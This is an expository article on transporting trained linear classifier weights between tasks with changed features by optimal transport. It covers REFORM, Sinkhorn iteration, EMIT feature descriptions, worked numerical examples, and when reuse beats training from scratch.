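# Transporting trained classifier weights between tasks through a feature correspondence, and when reuse beats training from scratch

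## What does it mean to reuse a trained classifier when the data change?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an e-mail to spam or not spam, or a scientific paper to a research topic. A computer fits the rule to labelled examples, and the rule works best on items like those examples. When the items change, one option is to transport the classifier's weights, the numbers that make up the fitted rule. This means matching the features (measured properties) of the old data to those of the new data, using that match to transfer each weight, and treating the result as a first guess that a few new labels can then correct. The technique belongs to transfer learning, the study of how data or models from one task can help with another. It is a form of model reuse, which requires the trained model from the old task but not necessarily the old data.

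In *Rectify Heterogeneous Models with Semantic Mapping*, Ye, Zhan and colleagues (2018) sorted papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning into ten classes based on the names of the conference sessions. They described each paper by keywords from that year's list of about 2,000 to 3,000, and gave each keyword a TF-IDF value, which is high when the word is frequent in that paper and rare in the others. The 2014 list differs from the 2013 list because topics come and go. Many 2013 papers have labels, but only a few 2014 papers do. The aim is to use the 2013 classifier to help sort the remaining 2014 papers. Sorting the 2013 papers is the source task, and sorting the 2014 papers is the target task.

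### A linear classifier and its errors

The classifier in this case is linear. It gives each class a score by multiplying every feature value by a coefficient, also called a weight, and adding up the products. With $d$ features and $C$ classes the coefficients fill a weight matrix $W$ with one row per feature and one column per class. For an item with feature values $x$,

$$f(x)=W^\top x,\qquad f_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}W_{jc}\,x_j ,$$

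and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The row for the word "kernel" holds ten numbers. If the one in the column for kernel methods is large and positive, every paper that uses the word moves towards that class.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on the gap between the scores and the true label. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Training usually relies on a smoother substitute, such as the squared difference between the scores and a vector with $+1$ for the right class and $-1$ for all the others. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the distribution $\mathcal D$ from which the items come,

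$$R_{\mathcal D}(W)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(W^\top x,y).$$

We cannot compute this number because we do not know $\mathcal D$, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a labelled sample. Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate, and the error rate on the target task is called the target error.

The trouble with few labels is a matter of counting. Take 2,500 keywords and ten classes, which makes 25,000 coefficients, and suppose two labelled papers per class, twenty in all. Each column of $W$ then has 2,500 unknowns and twenty examples to pin them down, so in general infinitely many matrices fit the twenty papers perfectly, and most of them sort other papers badly. A classifier with low empirical risk and high risk has overfitted. The usual defence is regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients:

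$$\min_W\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(W^\top x_i,y_i)+\lambda\|W\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared coefficients and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this on the target data alone is training from scratch. It keeps the coefficients small, but it cannot supply knowledge that the sample lacks. A keyword that occurs in none of the twenty papers gets a coefficient of exactly zero for every class, however telling it may be, and with twenty papers that is the fate of many keywords. The 2013 classifier has non-zero coefficients for a lot of those words, and that is the whole attraction of reusing it.

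### What can change

The feature set can change. The 2013 matrix has one row for each 2013 keyword, so it cannot multiply the vector of a 2014 paper until its rows are matched to the 2014 keywords. Online shops have the same problem. Ye and colleagues also described Amazon users by their reviews of the thousand or so most popular films and programmes, and that list changed from one three-year period to the next. Merging the two lists and entering zeros for absent words makes the multiplication possible, but it helps little because the 2013 papers have only zeros for a word that entered in 2014, so training leaves that word's coefficient at zero.

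The features can also stay the same while their distribution changes. Write the joint distribution of features and labels as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. If only $p(x)$ changes, the shift is called virtual drift or covariate shift. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a company mailbox and then installed at home, where private messages look unlike anything in the training data.

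The labels can also come to depend on the features in a new way, so that $p(y\mid x)$ changes. This is real drift, or concept drift in the narrow sense. Some papers, including *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009) gives an example from part-of-speech tagging, where the word "monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware. A coefficient learned for that word in one setting would push predictions toward the wrong tag in the other.

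Real cases mix these changes, which can be hard to separate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) illustrates mixed drift with credit-card fraud, treating customers' holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, though either event would plausibly change both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$. Unlabelled data are enough to show a change in $p(x)$, but detecting a change in $p(y\mid x)$ usually takes labels. Matching old and new words using the words alone therefore cannot reveal that a word's relation to the classes has changed.

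In *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), the benefit of retraining depended strongly on the kind of change. The experiment used artificial data streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through, and compared keeping the old model with retraining it on 2,000 new labels. On a stream where the labelling rule changed, the old model's accuracy was 0.604 and the retrained model's was 0.862. On a stream where only $p(x)$ changed, the accuracies were 0.894 and 0.896, so retraining made almost no difference. Real data will be less clear-cut, because a linear classifier is often only an approximation to the true dependence that is good where the old data lay. It can lose accuracy when new items fall elsewhere, even if $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed.

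Performance losses on real documents can be large. In *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, Liu, Han and Huang (2026) trained neural text classifiers on the earliest part of three collections and tested them on the latest part. They measured performance by micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all labels and has a maximum of 100.

| Collection | Old model, old period | Old model, new period | New model, new period |
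|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-science abstracts | 62.4 | 45.9 | 72.2 |
| EU legal documents | 81.1 | 64.5 | 86.1 |
| Clinical notes | 59.3 | 52.9 | 76.7 |

The gap between the last two columns overstates how much the old model's performance fell over time. For the computer-science abstracts, the old model scored about 16 points lower on the new period than on its own. The other 10 points of the gap arise because the new model does better on its own period than the old model did on its own, probably because recent years supply many more papers to train on. The loss is smaller over shorter spans. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2025) used customer reviews written between 2007 and 2014 and found drops of a little over 3 points between the first and last time slices for English, French and Danish.

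### Four ways to respond

Someone who holds an old classifier and a few new labels can

- use the old model as it is;
- train from scratch on the new labels;
- retrain on the old and new data together;
- adapt the old model with the new labels, without going back to the old data.

Daumé tested versions of all four on language tasks where the features keep their meaning, so no matching is needed. He adapted the old model by using its weights as a prior, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones unless the new data pull them away. The table gives his error rates in per cent for three target tasks.

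| Target task | Old model only | New data only | Old and new pooled | Old weights as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags, biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.99 |
| Named entities, news (CoNLL) | 2.49 | 2.95 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| Phrase chunks, one section of the Brown corpus | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.08 |

No option is best on every task. The biomedical abstracts differ greatly from the newspaper text of the source task, so the old model alone does poorly. Pooling is worse than using the new data alone, because the 950,000 old training examples outweigh the 11,000 new ones, and the prior does best. On the Brown section, where the source and target texts are very similar, the old model beats training from scratch by 3 points, and using the old weights as a prior is worse than leaving them unchanged. That last result may be due to Daumé's version of the prior, which had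 no adjustable strength; a stronger penalty might have kept the weights closer to values that already worked. All three tasks also had at least 11,000 labelled target examples, far more than the handful in the conference-paper case.

Pooling did better than the prior in two of the three rows, so it is worth trying for anyone who still has the old data. Often the old data are not available. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Guaranteed Distribution Adaptable Learning*, consider data that arrive as a stream, where storage and computing limits rule out keeping everything. Privacy and ownership can also prevent sharing, as when a hospital is willing to pass on a classifier but cannot pass on the patient notes behind it. Zhou and Tan (2022), in *Learnware*, add that holding a very large data set for repeated passes often takes more resources than people have, and that many users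 lack the skill to train a good model. A weight matrix for 2,500 keywords and ten classes, by contrast, has only 25,000 numbers. It is not perfectly private, since it reveals which words went with which classes, and Zhou and Tan concede that someone might reverse-engineer a model, though they think the risk is small.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest form of classifier reuse keeps the features fixed. Daumé credits it to Chelba and Acero, who in 2004 used an old model as the prior for a new one to restore capital letters to a speech recogniser's output, with newswire text as the source. Their approach amounts to biased regularisation, which adds the term $\lambda\|W-\hat W_0\|_F^2$ to penalise the distance of $W$ from the old weights $\hat W_0$, where ordinary regularisation penalises its distance from zero. In *Learnware* (2016), Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed a much broader programme, a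 market of trained models, each with a specification of what it is good for. A user could choose a suitable model and refine it with a little data instead of training one from scratch. Zhou wanted these models to be reusable, evolvable (able to cope with a changing environment) and comprehensible. In 2018, Ye and colleagues, including Zhou, took up the first two aims with a method called REFORM. It extends biased regularisation to changed feature sets by using a transport plan, a table of how much of each new feature corresponds to each old one. A later journal version, *Heterogeneous Few-Shot Model Rectification With Semantic Mapping*, adds the case where the labels differ between tasks. Distribution Adaptable Learning, a 2024 framework by Xu and colleagues, applies REFORM's transport step to a case REFORM does not address, where the features stay the same but their distribution drifts from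 one batch of data to the next. It uses both the few labelled items and the larger number of unlabelled items in each batch.

### Better than what, and with how many labels?

Whether reuse works depends on what it is compared with and, normally, on the number $n$ of labelled target examples. The central comparison is between the expected target error of the old classifier after it is adapted on those $n$ examples and that of a classifier trained from scratch on the same $n$. With enough labels, the target data determine the coefficients by themselves and starting from the old classifier helps little, so the comparison is most interesting when $n$ is small. REFORM's main experiments use two to twenty labelled examples per class.

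Training from scratch on two examples per class is a weak baseline, though, so beating it is limited evidence that transport helps. The old model may do as well as the transported classifier without any adjustment, if it can run on the new data at all. When the feature sets overlap, a simpler form of reuse needs no matching. It keeps the old coefficients for the shared features, sets the rest to zero, and uses the result as the prior. If the transported classifier beats training from scratch but only ties with this method, the gain came from the shared features and the correspondence added nothing. Reuse can also cause negative transfer, meaning a higher target error than the best comparable method that ignores the source.

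These methods are also hard to tune fairly, because the penalty strength $\lambda$ matters to all of them and choosing it well takes labelled data. Ye and colleagues had so few target examples that they ran all methods at default settings, so their comparison does not show how a well-tuned competing method would have performed.

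## How does a feature correspondence carry a classifier's weights to new data?

The 2013 classifier needs a row of weights for every 2014 keyword before it can score a 2014 paper. Ye and colleagues make each row by averaging the 2013 rows, with larger shares for the rows of similar keywords. They compute the shares with optimal transport, which finds the way to move mass from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost.

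### A transport plan between two feature sets

Here the mass sits on features. Each of the $d_1$ old features holds $1/d_1$ and each of the $d_2$ new features must receive $1/d_2$, so both sides add up to 1. These fixed amounts are the marginals, and they are uniform because every feature on a side counts equally. A cost matrix $Q$ holds the dissimilarity of new feature $n$ and old feature $m$ in its entry $Q_{nm}$. The numbers may come from the meanings of words or from statistics of the data; for now, take them as known. The transport plan is the matrix $T$ that solves

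$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{n,m}T_{nm}Q_{nm}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad T\mathbf 1=\tfrac1{d_2}\mathbf 1,\quad T^\top\mathbf 1=\tfrac1{d_1}\mathbf 1 ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The condition on $T\mathbf 1$ fixes the row sums, so each new feature receives its full amount. The condition on $T^\top\mathbf 1$ fixes the column sums, so all the mass of each old feature goes somewhere. Readers who look up the version by Xu and colleagues will find $T\mathbf 1$ in both conditions, which is a misprint. Without the transpose nothing constrains the columns, and every new feature could simply take its nearest old one, however many others had taken it already.

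This formulation goes back to Leonid Kantorovich's work on economic planning. It allows splitting, so half of a new feature's mass may come from one old feature and half from another. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves that splitting is unnecessary when the two sets have the same size $d$. The admissible plans, multiplied by $d$, are the matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns all sum to 1. The corners of that set are exactly the permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column. A linear cost always reaches its minimum at some corner, so at least one optimal plan pairs each new feature with one old feature. A one-to-one pairing is impossible when the sizes differ, but there is still an optimal plan with at most $d_1+d_2-1$ non-zero entries. For two lists of 2,500 keywords, that means fewer than 5,000 non-zero entries out of 6.25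 million.

### Entropy and the Sinkhorn iteration

In practice people usually solve a slightly different problem, which subtracts a multiple of the plan's entropy from the cost:

$$\min_T\ \sum_{n,m}T_{nm}Q_{nm}-\varepsilon H(T),\qquad H(T)=-\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}\log T_{nm},$$

under the same constraints. Entropy is high when the mass is spread over many entries, so the extra term rewards spreading, and $\varepsilon>0$ sets how much. The solution is then unique, which the plain problem does not guarantee. It is also much cheaper to compute. Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac (2023), in *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning*, put the simplex algorithm for the plain problem at the order of $d^3\log d$ operations and the entropic version at $d^2$ per iteration. For 2,500 features $d^3$ is about 16 billion and $d^2$ about 6 million.

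The sign of the entropy term causes confusion. Zhang, Germain and colleagues (2020), in *Target to Source Coordinate-wise Adaptation of Pre-trained Models*, write a plus, but their $H$ is $\sum T\log T$, the negative of the entropy, so their problem is the same as the one above. Montesuma and colleagues also write a plus, and the solution they give is correct only if their term is the negative entropy too. Xu and colleagues write a plus in front of $E(T)=-\sum T(\log T-1)$, which is the ordinary entropy plus a constant, so their plus is a misprint for a minus. Taken literally, the printed formula penalizes spreading the mass, and setting its derivatives to zero gives a plan that puts more mass on a pair of features the less alike they are.

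With the correct sign, calculus gives the form of the answer. Attach a multiplier $f_n$ to each row constraint and $g_m$ to each column constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $T_{nm}$ to zero yields

$$Q_{nm}+\varepsilon(\log T_{nm}+1)-f_n-g_m=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T_{nm}=u_nK_{nm}v_m,\quad K_{nm}=e^{-Q_{nm}/\varepsilon}.$$

The matrix $K$ turns costs into similarities: 1 for a perfect match, close to 0 for a poor one. All that remains is to find one factor $u_n$ per row and one factor $v_m$ per column that make the sums come out right. The Sinkhorn iteration does this by correcting the rows and the columns in turn,

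$$u\leftarrow\frac{\mathbf 1/d_2}{Kv},\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{\mathbf 1/d_1}{K^\top u},$$

with entrywise division, starting from $v=\mathbf 1$. Each row correction upsets the columns a little and the other way round, but the errors die out.

An example with two old and two new features shows the alternation. Suppose new feature A has similarity 1 to old feature 1 and 0.25 to old feature 2, while new feature B has similarity 1 to both. The table gives the shares (the plan multiplied by 2) after each correction.

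| Step | A from old 1, old 2 | B from old 1, old 2 | What is still off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 | columns sum to 1.30 and 0.70 |
| Columns | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.38, 0.71 | rows sum to 0.90 and 1.10 |
| Rows | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.35, 0.65 | columns sum to 1.03 and 0.97 |
| Limit | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | nothing |

B has the same cost for both old features, but it draws two thirds of its mass from old feature 2 because A uses most of old feature 1. A feature's shares therefore depend on the whole cost table, not just its own row. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a sharper plan but needs more rounds, so it takes more time.

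### From plan to weights

Write $W_{\text{old}}$ for the old weight matrix. The transported classifier is

$$W_0=d_2\,T\,W_{\text{old}},\qquad\text{or for one new feature and one class}\qquad (W_0)_{nc}=\sum_{m}\,(d_2T_{nm})\,(W_{\text{old}})_{mc}.$$

Row $n$ of $T$ sums to $1/d_2$, so multiplying it by $d_2$ makes its entries sum to 1 over the old features, and the new weight is a weighted average of the old weights. The factor is just $d$ when both sets have $d$ features. Without it, every weight would be 2,500 times too small with 2,500 keywords. The ranking of the classes would not change, because all scores would shrink by the same factor, but a prior that close to zero would make biased regularisation nearly the same as ordinary regularisation. If the marginals are not uniform, each row of $T$ has to be divided by its own sum instead.

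Ye and colleagues derive the formula from the features. They represent each keyword by a vector that describes its meaning. Given a transport plan, they approximate a new keyword by the point that minimises the plan-weighted squared distance to the old keywords' vectors. That point is the weighted average of the old vectors, with shares $d_2T_{nm}$. They then assume that averaging the old keywords' classifier weights with the same shares gives the new keyword's classifier weights. They justify this by noting that similar features usually have similar coefficients. In their example, the weights for "Trump" may be close to those for "Obama". This assumption is empirical, and optimal transport does not guarantee that it holds.

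Because of the averaging, every transported weight lies between the smallest and largest old weights for the same class. The mean weight of each class also stays the same, because the column sums make every old feature count equally in total. The plan does not depend on class, so all ten columns of the paper classifier use the same shares.

In Ye and colleagues' implementations, a keyword on both lists keeps its old weights. The plan transports weights only from the removed words to the added words, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ count only those words. Xu and colleagues, whose feature set never changes, transport all the rows.

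### Three weights, worked through

Suppose a classifier uses three features and has weights $(2,-1,0.5)$ for a single class. The new data contain the same features in a different order: new feature 1 is old feature 2, new feature 2 is old feature 3, and new feature 3 is old feature 1. The correct weights for the new data are the old ones in the new order, $(-1,0.5,2)$.

Let the cost be 0 for a true match and 1 for any other pair. The optimal plan puts $1/3$ on each true match and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this plan by 3 gives a permutation matrix, and the transported weights are exactly $(-1,0.5,2)$.

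Now add entropy with $\varepsilon=1/\ln 8\approx0.48$. The similarities are 1 for a match and $e^{-1/\varepsilon}=1/8$ otherwise. Every row and every column of $K$ already has the same sum, 1.25, so a single division finishes the Sinkhorn iteration and the shares are 0.8 for the match and 0.1 for each of the others:

$$3T=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\\0.8&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 3T\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2-0.8+0.05\\0.2-0.1+0.4\\1.6-0.1+0.05\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.55\\0.5\\1.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

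The costs give the correct match for every feature, but the two large weights have still moved towards the mean of the three weights. The weight 0.5 has not moved only because it equals that mean. Other values of $\varepsilon$ give the following results.

| $\varepsilon$ | Share of the true match | Transported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | $(-1.00,\ 0.50,\ 2.00)$ |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | $(-0.92,\ 0.50,\ 1.92)$ |
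| 0.48 | 0.80 | $(-0.55,\ 0.50,\ 1.55)$ |
| 1 | 0.58 | $(-0.05,\ 0.50,\ 1.05)$ |
| 5 | 0.38 | $(0.40,\ 0.50,\ 0.60)$ |

Just above $\varepsilon=1.09$ the first weight turns positive, so a feature that counted against the class begins to count for it. As $\varepsilon$ grows without limit, the plan approaches the one that spreads all mass evenly, as Peyré proves in general, and every weight approaches the mean, 0.5. With several classes, the weights in each column approach that column's mean. If the feature values are non-negative, as with keyword scores, the classifier in this limit assigns every item to the class with the largest mean weight.

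How small $\varepsilon$ needs to be depends on the number of features. With three features and $\varepsilon=0.48$, each of the two wrong matches has an eighth of the right one's similarity, so the right one keeps a share of about 0.8. With 2,500 features and the same 0-or-1 costs, there are 2,499 wrong matches and the right one's share drops to about 0.003. Bringing it back to 0.8 would require lowering $\varepsilon$ to about 0.11. Real costs are graded, so the figures will differ, but a setting that works on a short feature list can leave the right match with almost no share on a long one.

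Some spreading can still help. Suppose two old features have the same matching costs, and their weights are 2 and $-1$. A solver for the plain problem picks one of the two pairings arbitrarily. It is right half the time, and otherwise both weights are off by 3, a squared error of 18, so the expected squared error is 9. The entropic plan gives both new features the average weight, 0.5, so the squared error is always 4.5. It does this even as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, because it converges to the most evenly spread of the minimum-cost plans. For a first guess that a few labels will later correct, averaging is safer when the matching is ambiguous but adds needless error when the matching is clear.

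### The same operation on the inputs

Transporting the weights and leaving the data alone gives the same scores as transporting the data and leaving the weights alone. For a new item $x'$,

$$W_0^\top x'=(d_2TW_{\text{old}})^\top x'=W_{\text{old}}^\top\big(d_2T^\top x'\big).$$

The vector $d_2T^\top x'$ has one entry per old feature and estimates the item's values in the old coordinates, so the old classifier can run on it unchanged. Take $x'=(1,2,0)$ in the example with $\varepsilon=0.48$. The transported weights give a score of $-0.55+2\times0.5=0.45$. Mapping $x'$ back gives $(0.3,\,1.0,\,1.7)$, and scoring that vector with the old weights gives the same result, $0.6-1.0+0.85=0.45$. The exact map would have given $(0,1,2)$ and a score of 0, so the leakage in the plan raises the score by 0.45.

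*Transport and Merge* (2026) proves the corresponding result for layers inside large language models. It shows that applying a transported weight matrix is equivalent to mapping the target model's features into the source model's coordinates, applying the source matrix, and mapping the result back. If a classifier's classes have not changed, its outputs do not need to be mapped back.

For transport to work, the old classifier must score the mapped items as it would old items of the same class. Zhang and colleagues state the condition for any classifier, linear or not. If the classes are as frequent as before, and the mapped new items within each class have the same distribution as the old ones, then the old model has the same risk on the mapped items as on its own data. Checking this condition class by class requires new labels, so Zhang and colleagues match only the overall distribution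 of the inputs. Their method therefore misses any real change in how labels depend on features, as does feature transport.

The equivalence holds because the classifier is linear. A decision tree has no weight matrix to multiply, and a black-box model doesn't expose one, so the map can only be applied to the inputs. Zhang and colleagues mapped the inputs because a firm may depend on a model whose makers have left and which nobody can retrain. The advantage of transporting the weights is that new labels can be used to adjust the resulting matrix.

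### Where the transport is exact and where it fails

Suppose new feature vectors are an invertible linear function of old ones, $x'=Ax$, and that labels depend on the underlying item as before. The right new weights $w'$ must give every item its old score, so $w'^\top Ax=w^\top x$ for all $x$. That means $A^\top w'=w$, or

$$w'=(A^{-1})^\top w .$$

If $A$ only reorders the features, it is a permutation matrix, so its inverse equals its transpose and the formula reduces to $w'=Aw$. Transport gives the same result when the costs identify the matches and the plain plan is used. Ye and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both identify this as the case where the method transfers a classifier perfectly.

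Exact transfer is rarely possible unless the new features are a reordering of the old ones. For the transported weights to be exact for every possible set of old weights, the matrix $dT$ must equal $(A^{-1})^\top$. The entries of $dT$ cannot be negative, so neither can those of $A^{-1}$. If the entries of $A$ are also non-negative, as when each new feature is a sum of old ones, then $A$ and its inverse must each have exactly one non-zero entry in every row and column. Since the rows of $dT$ sum to 1, its non-zero entries are all 1, and $A$ is a permutation.

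The rule fails when a feature's unit changes. If a length in metres becomes a length in centimetres, its values grow by a factor of 100 and the right weight is a hundredth of the old one, but transport with a perfect match leaves the weight unchanged. The rule also fails when a feature's sign reverses. If the new data record errors where the old data recorded correct answers, the weight should change sign, but an average of positive weights with non-negative shares cannot be negative.

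Both changes can be added to the three-weight example. The features now keep their order, but the first has new units and the third a reversed sign, so $A=\mathrm{diag}(100,1,-1)$ and the right weights are $(0.02,-1,-0.5)$. A perfect match transports the old weights unchanged, as $(2,-1,0.5)$. An old item $x=(1,2,1)$ had a score of 0.5. In the new coordinates it is $(100,2,-1)$. The right weights still give it a score of 0.5, but the transported weights give it 197.5.

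Standardising each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both periods corrects for changes of unit but not for reversals. Units matter little for keyword scores computed the same way each year. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that unit changes and reversals are both problems for the plain formula, and one version of REFORM multiplies the transported weights by factors learned from the new labels.

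Other repairs change the map itself. Zhang and colleagues treat each numerical feature separately and send a new value to the old value at the same rank, so the new median goes to the old median. This undoes a change of unit without any labels, but it requires the old values of each feature and knowledge of which feature is which. Because it preserves order, it cannot detect a reversal. *Geometric Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport for Linear Regression in R^2* (2026) uses optimal transport between data points in the plane to estimate a rotation, a shift and a change of scale, then adjusts the coefficients of a fitted line to match. A line $y=ax+b$ that moves by $(q_1,q_2)$ keeps its slope, and its intercept becomes $b+q_2-aq_1$. After a rotation by $\theta$ the slope is $\tan(\arctan a+\theta)$. Averaging $a$ and $b$ does not produce these values. This method requires knowing in advance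 what kind of movement to look for.

Unequal feature counts cause trouble even when every unit is right. Let the old weights again be $(2,-1,0.5)$, and suppose the middle feature disappears while the other two stay as they were. The right new weights are $(2,0.5)$. Now each of the two new features must receive $1/2$, but each old feature has only $1/3$ to give. The cheapest plan therefore gives each survivor all of its true match and half of the vanished feature, and the shares are $2/3$ and $1/3$:

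$$\tfrac23(2)+\tfrac13(-1)=1,\qquad \tfrac13(-1)+\tfrac23(0.5)=0 .$$

The result is $(1,0)$, so the second feature has lost its influence. The column constraint causes this even without entropy, because it forces the weight of a vanished feature onto another feature. Keeping shared features out of the plan, as Ye and colleagues do, avoids this case. But a word that does go through the plan and has no real successor still passes its weights on to some new word. Peyré describes unbalanced variants of optimal transport that relax the fixed sums, which would let such a feature drop out.

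If every feature in the drifting data of Xu and colleagues has kept its meaning, the right map is $A=I$ and the old weights are still right. Any mass the plan places off the diagonal then distorts the classifier, and when $\varepsilon>0$ the plan always places some there. Transport improves on the old weights only where features have in effect taken over one another's roles.

### Moving samples instead of weights

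Most uses of optimal transport for changing data match examples rather than features. The plan has a row for each old example and a column for each new one, and the cost is the distance between the two. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Courty and co-workers that moves each old example to where the plan sends it among the new ones, keeps its label, and trains a new classifier on the moved examples. Peyré gives a variant that skips the training and assigns each new example the average of the old labels, weighted by the plan. REFORM does the same averaging on classifier weights instead of labels.

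The classifier is retrained in the new coordinates, so its weights can take any value. If a feature's values are all a hundred times larger in the new data, the moved examples are scaled up too, and training finds the smaller weight. Sign reversals remain a problem, because in one dimension the optimal transport plan matches low values with low values even if the feature's sign has flipped.

One obstacle to matching examples is the size of the transport plan. Zhang and colleagues work with fraud data of about ten million transactions, and a plan between two such sets would have $10^{14}$ entries, whereas a plan between two lists of 2,500 keywords has 6.25 million regardless of the number of papers. Another obstacle is that measuring the distance between an old and a new example requires common features, so a 2013 paper and a 2014 paper written in different vocabularies cannot be compared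 directly. Matching features has a similar problem, as Xu and colleagues note. A feature is a column of values, and two batches of different sizes give columns of different lengths, so each feature needs a description other than its raw column.

Feature transport suits reuse better than moving samples, mainly because it requires only the old weights and a description of each old feature. Moving samples requires the old examples and their labels, which are often unavailable. Ye and colleagues note that the descriptions can be computed while the old model is being trained and then passed on with the model. Xu and colleagues compute theirs from the previous batch of data, without its labels, and assume that this batch is still available when the next one arrives.

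## Where does the feature correspondence come from?

The transport plan depends on the data only through the cost matrix $Q$, so the choice of $Q$ determines the correspondence. Each feature needs a description that has the same form in both periods, and each entry of $Q$ is then the distance between two features' descriptions. The description can come from word meanings, the feature's relation to other features, or the distribution of its values. CO-Optimal Transport instead matches the items and the features of two data sets together.

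### Features with a known meaning

For the conference papers, Ye and colleagues described each keyword by its word2vec vector. Word2vec is a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. If $a_m$ is the vector of old keyword $m$ and $b_n$ that of new keyword $n$, the cost is the squared distance

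$$Q_{nm}=\|b_n-a_m\|^2 .$$

Building the correspondence from general word vectors takes no data from either task, so a small target sample doesn't make it worse. But the vectors have to suit the task. Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so a transport plan built on such vectors can transfer the weight of "good" to "bad". A general vector may also reflect the wrong sense of a word. In news text, "dropout" mostly refers to leaving school, while in a machine-learning paper it is a method for training neural networks.

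The link between a feature's description and its weight can be even weaker. In one task, the classifier sorts Amazon users by how helpful other customers find their reviews. Ye and colleagues described each film by features that a neural network extracts from its online picture, so two films with similar pictures get a low transport cost. But it isn't obvious why reviewing one of them should indicate the same thing about a user as reviewing the other.

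Correct feature names can beat wrong ones and still do worse than no names at all. TabLLM writes a table row out as text and asks a language model for the class. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compares TabLLM's published results with correct feature names, with altered names and with the bare values, using AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With no training examples, correct names beat altered ones by 0.107 on average over nine data sets. On the credit data set Credit-g, they beat altered names by 0.09 but scored 0.13 below the bare values. The bare-values condition also drops the surrounding sentence template, so the names may not account for the whole gap.

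Numerical columns are hard to align because they contain little text that indicates their meaning. *Diverse Unionable Tuple Search* (2025) tested several ways of turning database columns into vectors to align columns across tables. A version of the language model RoBERTa that embeds whole columns aligned them best on every benchmark. Another method, Starmie, embedded numerical columns poorly and missed matches on the benchmark with the most numerical columns.

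### Descriptions built from shared features

When nobody knows what the features mean, Ye and colleagues fall back on the features that both tasks share. Their procedure, EMIT (Encode Meta Information of features), describes every other feature by how the shared ones predict it. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ hold the shared features' values on the old items, one column per feature, and let $X_{\text{old}}$ hold the values of the $d_1$ features that only the old task has. EMIT solves

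$$\min_{A}\ \|X_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{old}}A\|_F^2+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{d_1}\|a_m\|_0 ,$$

where $a_m$ is column $m$ of $A$ and $\|a_m\|_0$ counts its non-zero entries. The first term asks for an accurate reconstruction and the second for one that uses few shared features. Solving the same problem on the new data gives a vector $b_n$ for each new feature. Since the entries of $a_m$ and $b_n$ refer to the same shared features, the squared distance between them makes sense as a cost.

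Suppose the shared words are "kernel" and "gradient". The old word "SVM" has the description $(0.9,0)$ and the old word "backpropagation" has $(0,0.8)$. A new word with the description $(0.1,0.7)$ is at squared distance 1.13 from "SVM" and 0.02 from "backpropagation", so most of its weight will come from "backpropagation".

Ye and colleagues solve the problem with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method. It picks the shared feature that best matches the column, fits the column, picks the shared feature that best matches what remains, and so on. It needs no labels, so it can use all the unlabelled target items. If two shared features are near-duplicates, however, the method may pick the first in the old data and the second in the new. The same feature then gets the descriptions $(0.9,0)$ and $(0,0.9)$, which are a squared distance of 1.62 apart.

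EMIT also discards the part of a feature that the shared features do not predict, which may be the part that made it useful. Every feature unrelated to all the shared features gets the same description, all zeros. The coefficients also depend on units, so the columns need a common scale first.

In their tests, Ye and colleagues kept only 10 per cent of the features in both tasks and divided the rest at random between the old task and the new one. With 20 features, only two are shared, so each feature is described by just two numbers. Because the split was random, no new feature had a true counterpart among the old ones, only more or less similar ones. On nine data sets, they compared the plain EMIT-transported prior with one that keeps the shared weights and sets the others to zero. The transported prior gave higher accuracy on three, by at most 0.03, and lower accuracy on six, by up to 0.06.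 On this evidence, an EMIT correspondence is weak when used as it stands, although the setting was hard.

### Comparing the distributions of single features

In a drifting stream, all features persist. Xu and colleagues describe each feature by its marginal distribution, the distribution of its values without regard to the other features, and offer two ways to compare marginals.

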